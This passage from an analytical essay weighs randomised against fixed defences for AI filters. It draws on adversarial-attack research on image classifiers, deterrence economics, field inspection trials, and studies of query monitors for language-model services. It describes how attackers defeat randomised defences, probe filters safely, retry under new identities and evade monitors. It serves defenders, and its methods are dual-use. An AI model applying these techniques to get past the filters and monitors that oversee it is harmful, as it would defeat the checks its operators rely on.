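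Dbouk and Shanbhag measured how much computation a random draw saves on image classifiers. With four copies of a standard network, running all of them took 4.4 billion arithmetic operations per image, while running one chosen at random took 1.1 billion. Accuracy under their attack was almost the same, at 52.15% for the full set and 52.13% for the random draw, which used a set trained for random selection. Across their comparisons, running one member at random saved between half and three-quarters of the computation at similar accuracy.

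They also point out a risk in averaging classifiers' scores, which is a common way to combine them. The average can have a higher adversarial risk than the worst of the classifiers, whereas a random draw among them never does. This doesn't undermine the two-class theorem, which uses voting rules instead of averages, but a firm can't assume that averaging its filters' scores will give it the fixed rule that the theorem guarantees.

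The savings may not matter for small classifiers, but they matter more if each checker is a large language model and the firm inspects millions of messages a day. The fair comparison is then between a random draw and the best fixed filter the firm could run for the same money, and the two-class theorem does not show which is better.

### Replacing the draws with a fixed vote

A firm with a randomised filter might want to make it deterministic so that auditors can replay its decisions. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) describes a general method. The firm makes a number of random draws once, stores them, runs the filter on every input with each stored draw, and takes the majority verdict as the final decision.

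The method works for inputs on which the randomised filter is clearly more often right than wrong, even under the worst permitted change. If the filter errs 10% of the time on such an input, most draws in a large enough set will almost certainly be right. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the stored draws, because it covers every permitted change at once.

If the randomised filter has an adversarial risk of ε, the bound on the fixed vote's risk is weaker, at about 2ε plus a small allowance for an unlucky set of draws. The factor of two arises because an input that the randomised filter gets wrong half the time adds only half an error to its risk, but may add a whole error once the verdict is fixed.

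The proof also requires many draws. Ahmadi and colleagues set the number at (100/η²) × log(N/δ), where N is the number of changes open to the attacker, δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky set of draws, and η is how far below one-half the filter's error rate has to be. With a million possible changes, an η of 0.1 and a δ of 1%, that comes to well over 100,000 runs per message. Far fewer may be enough in practice. Their image experiments used a vote of 11 networks, each trained with its own stored draw.

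The guarantee doesn't cover the two checkers, because under attack a coin flip between them gives the wrong answer exactly half the time, so no majority is reliably right. Suppose the firm makes 11 draws and gets A six times and B five times. The majority vote will always match A's verdict, and an attacker who knows this will disguise every invoice to get past A. The firm has replaced a filter that stopped half the attacks with one that stops none. To stop them with a fixed rule, it would have to block every invoice that either checker flags and accept 4% false alarms.

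## How have randomised defences held up when tested?

Researchers have mostly tested randomised defences on image classifiers, which an attacker tries to fool by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. They usually report accuracy under attack, the share of altered images that the classifier still labels correctly. A weak attack makes this figure too high. Several randomised defences looked strong at first, then lost much or all of that accuracy once somebody designed an attack that accounted for the randomness.

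### Random resizing, and attacks that average

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), by Cihang Xie and colleagues, describes a defence that changes each image before classification. The software resizes the image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. That gives 12,528 combinations, so if an attacker designs an alteration for one of them, the software will almost certainly use a different one. The defence needed no retraining and little extra computing. Combined with an adversarially trained classifier, it came second in the defence track of a 2017 contest, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

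Xie's team designed alterations against a small set of combinations at once. Under their best attack, an ordinary classifier with this defence still correctly labelled 32.8% of the images it had originally got right. They thought attacking the full range of combinations would be computationally impossible.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, did it with a simple change to the usual gradient attack, in which the attacker alters the input in many small steps. With random resizing, the gradient depends on the draw, and a step that helps against one draw may not help against the next. So at each step the attacker makes several random draws, computes the gradient for each, and follows the average. This works because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average:

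∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇f(t(x)) ]

Here t is the random transformation, f is the classifier's score, and E is the average over draws of t. The attacker needs to know how the defender draws t, but not which t will come next. The method is called expectation over transformation.

An attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the resizing defence from 32.8% to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the altered image fooled the classifier on all ten random draws, so their successful images could be reused.

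*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, including two others that used random draws. The first cropped images or rebuilt them from patches of clean images, and its designers had credited much of its strength to the attacker not knowing the draw. Its best versions had kept over 60% accuracy in earlier tests, but the new attack cut this to zero. The second switched off random parts of the neural network. Its designers had tested it against an attack that took only one step, but an attack that averaged ten draws at each step also cut its accuracy to zero. On the same small images and with the same limit on alterations as the second defence, an adversarially trained classifier with no randomness kept 47% accuracy.

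### Most defences had too little randomness

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that attacks could break five randomised defences without averaging over random draws, which researchers had generally assumed was necessary. Others had already broken these defences by averaging, but this study used a single draw per step and, in most cases, smaller steps. The attacks still succeeded between 96.1% and 100% of the time. Against random resizing, the attack without averaging needed 200 gradient computations, whereas the averaging attack had used 30,000.

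An ordinary attack takes hundreds of small steps, each with a new draw of the defence's randomness, so the random errors largely cancel out. Averaging gradients over several draws at each step helped the attack only when the noise was heavy. Against one defence with heavy noise, averaging raised the attack's success rate from 34.8% to 40.3%, using 1,000 gradient computations both with and without averaging.

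Adding more randomness creates another problem, because the classifier also has to cope with it on honest inputs. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of input whose scores centre on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier separates them at zero, and the defence adds noise that shifts scores upwards by 1 on average. Suppose that the noise also has a standard deviation of 1 and that the attacker can move any score by 0.5. Their formulas then give these results:

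| Version of the classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, dividing line unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, dividing line moved to suit it | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, with a vote over very many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Under attack, the noisy versions get fewer answers right than the classifier with no noise. They look more robust in the last column, the measure Gao and colleagues use, only because they already get many answers wrong before the attack, which leaves fewer for an attacker to change. As the designer restores accuracy on ordinary inputs, the apparent gain in robustness shrinks and then disappears.

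Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with real images. BaRT, a defence from 2019, applied up to 25 kinds of random transformation, and other researchers broke it three years later. Gao and colleagues tested versions of BaRT with up to six kinds. Training the classifier to handle the transformations raised its accuracy on ordinary images above 90%, but attacks on it then succeeded nearly every time.

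### A mixture that seemed to beat adversarial training

The defences above add noise to a single classifier. Pinot and colleagues instead tested a random choice between two classifiers, which their theorem supports. They trained the first adversarially and the second on images altered to fool the first, then used the first 80% of the time and the second 20%.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the mixture's accuracy under attack was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained classifier. Under a different attack, the figures were 0.53 and 0.35. On unaltered images, the mixture was slightly less accurate than the single classifier, at 0.80 compared with 0.83. The test avoided the mistakes of 2017 because the attacker knew both classifiers and the odds, and could compute the average exactly. Pinot and colleagues still warned that they had no guarantee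 against better attacks.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that when a defence picks at random between two classifiers, following their averaged gradient can mean attacking a compromise between them that the defender never uses. Suppose an attacker can move an input by one unit in any direction. Moving it 0.9 units north fools the first classifier, and moving it 0.9 units east fools the second. The averaged gradient may point north-east, but a full unit in that direction is only about 0.7 north and 0.7 east, which fools neither. An evaluator using this attack would record a perfect defence, although going north would beat it half the time if each classifier were equally likely to be picked.

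Their own attack takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. For each, it looks for a change to the input that would fool that classifier too, and keeps the change unless the mixture's average accuracy goes up.

They rebuilt the mixture with a small network. It scored 61.1% under the averaging attack and 40.7% under theirs, while a single adversarially trained network scored 45.7%. The mixture also did worse than the single network with all five network designs and all four image sets they tried. When they varied the odds, always using the adversarially trained classifier worked best.

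This shows that one practical method for building a mixture of classifiers made things worse. It doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns a penalised attacker and an ideal second classifier.

More effort with the averaging attack, which was the wrong one, would not have exposed the problem. When Dbouk and Shanbhag restarted it ten times from random points, the mixture's measured accuracy rose slightly, to 63.0%. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes a related criticism of five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had published. One sign is that random guessing finds successful attacks that gradient-based search misses. Other researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a noisy defence was sound, but some unsound defences show none of them.

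Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested a random choice among three classifiers that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. The mixture was right 43.4% of the time under the averaging attack and 14.9% under Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, even though each classifier withstood about 87% of the attacks designed for another. If no alteration could fool more than one classifier, the mixture would have been right at least two-thirds of the time, so single alterations that fool several must have been common. Testing whether existing attacks on one classifier also fool another can't rule this out, because nobody designed those attacks to fool more than one.

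### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

A newer kind of defence has held up better. DiffPure, published in 2022, adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. This is meant to remove the attacker's alteration along with the noise.

DiffPure's designers reported 71.3% accuracy under attack. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommended better ways to test such defences, which lowered the figure to 51.1%. *ADBM* (2024) lowered it again, to 45.8%, by computing gradients through the whole cleaning process and averaging over many draws. More steps and draws made no difference, so 45.8% may be close to DiffPure's true accuracy, at least under that type of attack. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) also describes randomised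 cleaning as particularly vulnerable to adaptive attacks when the attacker computes gradients accurately.

Testing randomised defences takes a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one attack on a diffusion defence processed 16 images a day on each high-end GPU, and the classifier sometimes mislabelled images that it had got right on another random draw. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) left one diffusion defence out of its adaptive tests because of the computation required. Much of that computation comes from the diffusion model, but averaging over random draws multiplies it by the number of draws. Researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in such tests, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

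Attackers face this cost too, but Athalye and colleagues argue that it shouldn't count as robustness, since a defence that takes ten seconds to beat is no more robust than one that takes one second. That seems right when an attacker can reuse the result. The argument is less convincing when each attack takes an hour of GPU time and wins a single $480 payment, though even then GPU time would have to be expensive to matter.

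### How much of the protection comes from the randomness?

Lucas and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of randomness in three randomised defences. They made a fixed version of each by using the same noise for every input, then attacked both versions.

One defence tested was randomised smoothing, in which the classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. With about five copies or more, the version with fixed noise was as hard to attack as the random one, even though the attacker knew the noise and could prepare for it. The original defence used 100 copies. Fixing the noise does forfeit smoothing's mathematical guarantee, which requires fresh random noise. Another defence cleaned images with a model that scores how natural they look, and its fixed and random versions performed nearly identically under attack.

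Randomness did matter for DiffPure. Under attack, the defence kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% when fully random. Three alternating patterns did as well as full randomness. Lucas and colleagues stress that the fixed version kept 76% of the original's robustness, and conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning. But fixing the noise also almost tripled the error rate, from 12% to 33%.

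It's unclear how much of that difference would remain under a stronger attack. Lucas and colleagues used a standard attack, and later tests of DiffPure suggest that 88% is much too high. If random noise mainly confuses weak attacks, stronger ones should narrow the gap between the two versions. The experiment supports the claim that a fixed defence can keep most of the benefit, but it doesn't show that the randomness was worthless.

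### Sending the same thing again

In all these tests, the attacker gets one scored attempt per image or must succeed on most draws. Lucas and colleagues also consider an attacker who sends the same input repeatedly and needs only one success. They call this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

If a randomised defence stops an input with probability p on each independent try, it stops all N tries with probability pᴺ. In the payment example, a randomised filter blocks a given harmful message with probability 0.999. Its chance of blocking all 1,000 copies is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the fraudster has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A deterministic filter that blocks the message once will block every copy.

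Lucas and colleagues measured how much repeated tries help an attacker by running 100,000 noisy copies of each test image through a classifier and grouping the results into votes. A vote over more copies varies less from one try to the next, so repeated tries help the attacker less. But even with votes over 100 copies, the randomised version became less accurate than the fixed one as the number of tries grew.

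The formula overstates the harm of randomness in the payment example. If misses are scattered at random, sending 1,000 different messages gives the same 63% chance against the deterministic filter. Randomness helps the fraudster only if new variants are harder to produce than copies, or if the filter tends to treat variants alike. Both are often true. A filter that catches one version of a scam will probably catch a light rewording, and someone trying to upload a particular banned picture may not want a different one.

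Resending a message also takes no skill, whereas altering one without spoiling it does.

Repetition is less of a threat if the firm punishes failed attempts or makes the filter return the same answer to repeated messages.

### Why fixed defences are easier to test

Lucas and colleagues argue that randomness also hinders evaluators by interfering with a common check on gradient attacks. The evaluator runs a second attack that uses only the classifier's decisions. If the second attack does better, the gradients are misleading and the defence is probably weaker than the gradient attack suggested. But randomness disrupts the second attack too, so the check may miss the problem in a randomised defence.

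For deterministic defences, they propose a more direct check. The evaluator picks a few directions in which to alter an image, lays a grid over the permitted combinations, and tests every point, which takes only one run each. The evaluator then runs a gradient attack restricted to the same directions. If the grid finds errors that the gradient attack misses, the defence has made those errors harder for gradient attacks to find without removing them.

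They compared the grid with a single gradient attack on a deterministic defence that other researchers had already broken. Of the images that any method could get misclassified, the grid found 95% and the gradient attack found 63%. On an undefended classifier, the figures were 98% and 92%. So the defence had mostly made its errors harder to find.

The grid covers at most six directions out of thousands, so finding no problem there doesn't show that a defence is sound. This defence was deterministic and still gave misleading results, so removing randomness isn't enough to prevent them. It does make one way of detecting them much less work. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a randomised defence also test a deterministic version of it.

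### Attackers who see only verdicts

Nearly all the failures above involve an attacker with a copy of the defence. Randomness has a better record against attackers who know less, and some of its strongest critics accept this. Gao and colleagues say that random changes to inputs make attacks harder for someone who can send only a few queries and doesn't know how the changes work. Lucas and colleagues cite evidence that randomness helps against query-based attacks.

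Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, compared three randomised defences against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Randomness helped against attackers who knew only public information and against those who knew the classifier but not the defence. Attackers who knew everything beat all three defences, although more randomness forced them to take more steps or alter the samples more. The researchers scored only one attempt per original image because they thought near-copies would inflate the success rate. This rule excludes the persistent attacker whom Lucas and colleagues worry about, so the results make randomness look more effective than it would be on a system that allows retries.

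Randomisation also seemed to help older security filters. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018) studied random forests, which decide by a vote among many simple decision trees. In an ordinary forest trained on spam, 9 of the 57 features appeared in at least 80% of the trees, so a spammer could concentrate on those. Yang and Chen trained the trees to rely on a wider range of features, then used a random selection of trees for each message.

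When a spammer could change up to four features, the spammer's success rate fell from 64% to 35%. On a set of network intrusions with up to three changes, the attacker's success rate fell from 95% to 55%. The filters caught nearly as many unaltered attacks as before.

Those gains combine the effects of different training and random selection. On the intrusion data, attackers needed to change about as many features with random selection as without it, which suggests that most of the gain there came from the training. Random selection did help somewhat on the spam data. The simulated attackers were also unsophisticated. They made random changes to 50 messages, noted which changes finally got a message through, and then applied the most successful ones first. Nobody designed an attack specifically for the random selection, and the image defences of 2017 also looked good until people designed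 attacks specifically for them.

Sethi and colleagues warn that a determined attacker learns to imitate honest traffic when faced with strict filters, and they think the same happens with randomised groups of classifiers.

Randomising the payment filter slows an attacker's search for better forgeries, but some forgeries still get through during the search. Suppose a fraudster has two versions of a forged invoice, which the filter passes 2% and 3% of the time. With a private copy of the filter that shows these odds, the fraudster could immediately see which version is better. A fraudster who sees only verdicts would have to send each version about 3,800 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test. About 7,400 of those invoices would be visibly rejected, but about 190 would get through.

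Noise protects the firm best when an attacker needs a method that works reliably, for instance to sell it to others. It helps less against a forger who wants only one payment, because that forger doesn't need to know which version is better.

Randomness can also make a successful attack harder to reuse. In Xie's experiments, alterations designed over many steps often failed when the image's position in the frame changed by a single pixel, even though there were only four possible positions. A buyer of stolen attacks would therefore find them less reliable. But attackers who average over the random draws from the start can find alterations that work nearly every time, as Athalye and colleagues did, so this benefit also depends on the attacker not having a copy of the defence.

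### Tests on language models and agents

There is much less evidence about language models. The closest test to the payment agent is *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tested defences for AI agents that look at web pages as images. The attacker runs an online shop and subtly alters what the agent sees. When the attacker didn't know about the defence, adding random noise to the images kept accuracy at 39.6%. An attacker who knew about it, and averaged over just two draws of the noise per step, reduced accuracy to 12.1%.

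The same experiment tested a deterministic defence, ordinary JPEG compression, whose accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. The margins of error for the two defences' final accuracies overlap widely, so the test doesn't show that random noise was better than a fixed transformation.

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a randomised defence for text called MaskPure. It hides random words in a message, has a language model fill the gaps, and repeats this with different words. MaskPure matched or beat comparable defences in its designers' tests. The survey lists it as a good candidate for an audit with adaptive attacks, the kind of test that most of the image defences failed.

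## Does unpredictability help when being caught is costly?

In most of these tests, the attacker loses nothing when a defence blocks an attempt. A smuggler or a tax cheat does lose something when caught, which changes how useful unpredictability is.

Let p be the chance that an attempt passes, G what the attacker gains if it passes, and L what the attacker loses if it fails. On average, an attempt pays only when

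pG > (1 − p)L,

or, rearranged, when p is greater than L/(G + L). If success is worth $100 and failure costs $10, the chance of passing has to be above about 9%.

Suppose an attacker facing these stakes puts the chance of getting past the check at 5%. An attempt would lose $4.50 on average, so the attacker stays away. But if the check is fixed and the attacker can test it without risk, the attacker can find out whether the attack will work and go ahead only if it will. The opportunity is then worth $5 on average. If the check instead passes each attempt at random 5% of the time, passing a test doesn't change the odds for the next attempt, and attacking still loses money on average.

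The benefit is smaller when the check is weak. If half of all attempts pass, this attacker will try whether or not they can test first, and a harmless test only spares them the occasional $10 loss. Randomness deters people only if the average chance of passing is already below the threshold.

Randomness also stops working when L is close to zero. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt fails 99 times on average before succeeding. If each failure costs $10, the attacker loses $990, far more than the $100 prize, but at 10 cents per failure the loss is only $9.90. The attacker can then get past a random check by resending the same message, as Lucas and colleagues warned, while a fixed check that blocks the message once will keep blocking it.

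The rule depends on what attackers believe about p, and they may learn slowly or guess badly. Two field experiments tested how people respond to real inspectors.

### Drunk drivers in Rajasthan

In 2010 and 2011, police in the Indian state of Rajasthan ran evening checkpoints for drunk drivers as a randomised trial, first with 40 police stations and then with 183. Such checks had been extremely rare. Police impounded the vehicles of drivers they caught, and courts usually fined them 2,000 rupees, about $50. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of placing the checkpoints. The local police chief named the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations always used the best place, on the same day of the week where possible, while others moved among all three on random days.

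Night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% at stations with checkpoints, compared with stations that had none. The paper's detailed results show that these figures are averages over rotating and fixed checkpoints, although they are given in its abstract as the effect of rotating checkpoints. At stations with rotating checkpoints, accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%, but the evidence on deaths is weaker. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary based on an earlier analysis, gives reductions of 29% and 30% for rotating checkpoints.

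The arrests suggest that drivers learned where the fixed checkpoints were. Police caught fewer drunk drivers per night when they checked more often at fixed checkpoints, but not at rotating ones. The gap between the two also grew over the weeks.

However, the trial did not isolate unpredictability, because the rotating checkpoints covered two roads that the fixed ones did not. A predictable timetable covering all three roads might have achieved part of the same effect. Fixed checkpoints also made some drivers wary of other roads. When the campaign ended, police at every station checked the second-best location. Compared with stations that had run no campaign, they caught 63% fewer drunk drivers at stations that had used rotating checkpoints and 32% fewer at stations that had used fixed ones, where police had not checked that road before.

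Banerjee and colleagues used the results to model what the police should have done. Given what drivers believed at the start, the best campaign would have lasted 100 days, long enough to convince them that police were checking every road. If drivers had already known how the police operated, it would have lasted only 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the favourite road.

### Fish sellers in Chile

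Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish breed. A vendor caught selling fresh hake faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings, and lost the fish. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) studied 106 groups of vendors, each of which moved between several street markets during the week. For September 2015, they assigned 39 groups to inspections on a predictable schedule, 44 to inspections on varying days, and the rest to none. Mystery shoppers then tried to buy hake.

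Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points compared with markets without inspections. Predictable ones reduced it by 6 points, which could have been chance. The difference between the two was statistically significant. Vendors on predictable schedules tended to keep selling at the markets that inspectors didn't visit, though this evidence is weaker because the inspectors chose which markets to visit.

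Weekly visits reduced sales by 16 points and twice-weekly visits by 7, but a gap that large could easily have arisen by chance, so the trial doesn't establish that more frequent inspections were less effective. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak attribute the gap to vendors learning the inspectors' habits faster when visits were more frequent.

There is better evidence that vendors learned to avoid fines. Some hid hake behind the stall. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed it had been caught legally in August, before the ban, and inspectors were lenient about frozen fish. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were doing one or the other. Shoppers found neither practice in markets far from any inspections. Changing the days of the visits did not prevent either practice, because both worked whenever the inspector came.

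Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also give a reason to make inspections predictable. Suppose inspectors cover two markets, and vendors stop selling at a market when the chance of an inspection there exceeds 30%. If the inspectors have enough staff for a 40% chance at one market, concentrating on it stops sales there, while splitting their time gives each market a 20% chance and stops no sales. With twice the staff, they can give both markets a 40% chance and stop sales at both. So in the long run, spreading inspections at random is best only if there are enough of them.

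### Test flights and airport profiling

Airports can't search every passenger thoroughly. In the late 1990s, the United States introduced a computer system, CAPS, that scored passengers on their ticket-buying history and selected a few per cent for extra checks. The government kept the scoring method secret, but *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) argued that a terrorist group could defeat the system anyway, because passengers can tell when they have been selected.

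The group would send members on ordinary flights without weapons. If the system selected one of them, staff would search that person, find nothing and let them board, so the test would cost little more than the ticket. The group would then assign the real attack to a member who had flown repeatedly without being selected.

Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a thorough search finds a weapon 75% of the time and an ordinary one 25% of the time, and that the airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If it picks all 8% at random, it catches 0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29% of attackers. If it picks 6% by profile and 2% at random, an attacker whom the profile always ignores has only a 2% chance of a thorough search, so the airport catches 26% of such attackers. In their simulations, profiling did worse than random selection once the attackers' group required four test flights without being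 searched thoroughly.

The difference is only three percentage points, and it depends on guessed detection rates. Under the same assumptions, the random system would catch 43% of attackers if ordinary searches succeeded 40% of the time instead of 25%. Improving the check that everyone goes through would help far more than changing how the airport chooses people for the extra one.

*How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (Martonosi and Barnett, 2006) added deterrence to the argument. In its model, a group attacks only if its chance of success is above some threshold, which plays the same role as L/(G + L). In one example, a lone terrorist needs at least a 25% chance of success. The system has a 60% chance of selecting him for a thorough search, which he would get through 15% of the time. Otherwise he faces an ordinary search, which he would get through 80% of the time.

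Without a test flight, his chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%, so he attacks. With one, he learns which search to expect. He gives up if the system selects him, because 15% is below his threshold, and otherwise attacks with an 80% chance of success. The test flight makes the public safer by reducing the overall chance of a successful attack to 0.4 × 80% = 32%. It also benefits him, because he avoids an attack that would probably fail.

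This result holds only if he is alone. If he had one accomplice and the system scored the two independently, there would be a 64% chance that it would ignore at least one of them. Sending that person would give a 51% chance of a successful attack, which is higher than without testing. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that groups have unlimited members whom the authorities can't connect, and conclude that neither side has made a persuasive case. Someone attacking an AI filter is usually closer to the position of a group with unlimited members, because rewriting a message is much easier than recruiting another terrorist.

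### When random checks favour the attacker

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program from the University of Southern California, to randomise the schedule of vehicle checkpoints, and later of dog patrols. James Butts, who oversaw law enforcement at the city's airports, said in Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* that terrorists may watch a target for 18 to 36 months, looking for patterns. ARMOR was designed for a game in which the defender has to commit to a policy first and the attacker can study it before acting.

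The new checkpoints found three firearms and three cars carrying drugs. Nobody published a comparison with the old schedule, so these finds don't show that randomness helped. The absence of a terrorist attack is also weak evidence, since attacks on any one airport are rare.

Random checks deter train fare dodgers because the fine is much larger than the fare. A group that uses suicide bombers may not care about losing one, so its L could be close to zero. L could even be negative, because an arrest might frighten the public and force the authorities to ground other flights in case there were more bombers. Such a group could prepare for the lightest search and send several people. If it sent three, the chance of stopping them all would be about 2% at the 29% detection rate from the earlier example.

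Designers of other safeguards also can't rely on random screening as much as on screening everyone. If every passenger goes through a check that reliably finds large bombs, the crew can concentrate on smaller threats, but if only some passengers are checked, the crew has to prepare for large bombs too. The payment firm can check every payment against its $500 limit at almost no cost, so it has no reason to check only some. Random selection makes more sense for human review, which is too expensive to apply to everything.

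### What a blocked message costs

A block alone costs an attacker almost nothing, so L depends mainly on what the firm does next. Suppose it suspends a sender after five blocked messages. If the fraudster can replace a throwaway email account for 50 cents, each block costs about 10 cents. An attempt to steal $480 is then profitable on average if its chance of success is above 0.02%. The learned filter misses 0.1% of harmful messages, so even random guessing is profitable. If the fraudster instead needs an approved supplier account worth $2,000, each block costs about $400 and the chance of success must be above 45%.

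Those averages overstate the firm's protection, because a fraudster could stop after four blocks and keep the account. Suspensions also hurt honest suppliers. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of honest invoices and the firm never resets the count, an honest supplier will reach five blocks after about 500 invoices. A person should probably review the blocked messages before the firm suspends anyone.

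Identity checks raise L by making accounts harder to replace, and anonymous accounts lower it. Suspending an account does not stop an attacker who has downloaded a copy of the filter from searching offline for inputs that evade it.

Even on a live system with strict penalties, attackers may be able to test the filter safely. A fraudster with a supplier account could send a genuine invoice worded like the planned forgery. If it passes, a fixed filter that judges only wording will probably pass the forgery too, and the firm has no grounds to punish anyone for the test.

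Random human review adds a risk that a fraudster can't remove by testing the filter, but occasional review deters a single theft only if the penalty is large. Suppose the fraudster knows the forgery will pass the filter, but a reviewer who always recognises forgeries checks one payment in twenty. The fraudster has a 95% chance of getting $480, so the attempt pays unless being caught costs more than $9,120. Losing the supplier account would not cost that much, though a criminal prosecution might.

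Review works much better against repeated theft. If someone sends 50 such invoices, there is about a 92% chance that the reviewer checks at least one. The firm can then block the forgery and look for earlier payments like it.

### Can the firm detect the search itself?

A firm could raise L further by detecting when somebody is searching for a miss, even if each message looks harmless. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed this for attackers who can only send queries. An attacker refining an input has to send many similar versions, so the defender stores recent queries and looks for new ones that are too close to them. The firm then has to log these queries as part of the filter's state.

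Honest users also send similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which look nearly identical. It also describes a method that flags accounts with many queries near the boundary between two verdicts, but an attacker who has reached that boundary may already be close to succeeding. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks similarity detectors can catch at a given false-alarm rate.

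Language models make the problem harder because an attacker can ask for the same thing in very different words. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that links related queries within a session and examines how they connect, because simply adding up similarities can flag honest users who are refining a request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested another kind of monitor, which tracked signs of harm across each conversation, on 6,000 conversations with six models. It missed nearly nine in ten successful attacks and flagged more than one in seven harmless conversations, so a harmless conversation was more likely to be flagged than a successful attack.

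Most of these methods also work only if the service can tell which queries come from the same person. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes defences that review a user's history and block the user when evidence of misuse builds up, but notes that attackers may switch accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, conclude that monitoring across requests fails when attackers can keep retrying under new identities, unless the service can link those identities or make new ones costly.

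A more encouraging result comes from a related problem, the copying of a language model by collecting its answers through many accounts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) added simulated copying campaigns to real chat traffic. Each campaign used 50 accounts, none of which sent more than a typical user. Monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught almost nothing. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar interests caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When the accounts also sent ordinary messages as cover, the best version still caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks.

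But the copying accounts made up 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught them reliably without too many false alarms. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, 50 copying accounts would be only 0.05%. Real campaigns can be much larger. Khilar cites a report by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, of copying through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

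Monitoring can reduce the attacker's gain even when it catches nobody. In Khilar's tests, campaigns that evaded every detector improved the copied model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. Monitoring also worked better when combined with other evidence about who owned the accounts. Once the service knew 30% of a campaign's accounts, it could use their queries to find nearly all the others, though this test assumed the service knew how many accounts the campaign had.

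Honest testing can look the same as an attack. When Khilar simulated customers running a standard maths test from 3 or 10 accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for copying. An auditor searching for a filter's misses would send much the same messages as an attacker would. The firm would therefore need to know which accounts belong to its auditors, and those accounts would be useful to anyone who wanted to probe the filter without being suspended.

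## Does changing the filter over time help?

If a firm can't reliably spot people searching for messages its filter misses, it can try to make their findings go out of date. It could make a new random draw for each message, or keep one deterministic filter for a fixed period, such as a week, and then replace it.

Resending a blocked message is more likely to work against a filter that makes a fresh draw each time than against one that changes weekly. Suppose both filters miss 0.1% of harmful messages, and each week's filter misses an unrelated 0.1%. With fresh draws, a fraudster who resends one message 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting it through. The weekly filter gives the same result for that message all week, so a year of resending amounts to only 52 separate tries, with about a 5% chance that any succeed. But once a message passes the weekly filter, it will keep passing until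 the firm replaces that filter.

Replacing the filter every week is a form of moving-target defence. The best-known example of such a defence comes from operating systems.

### Shuffling a computer's memory

Some programs have bugs that let an attacker choose which instructions the computer runs next. The attacker can direct it to code already in memory, such as a library function that runs any command it receives, but needs to know the code's address. If every computer loads the library at the same address, one attack works on all of them. Most modern operating systems use memory-layout randomisation, which makes the address vary.

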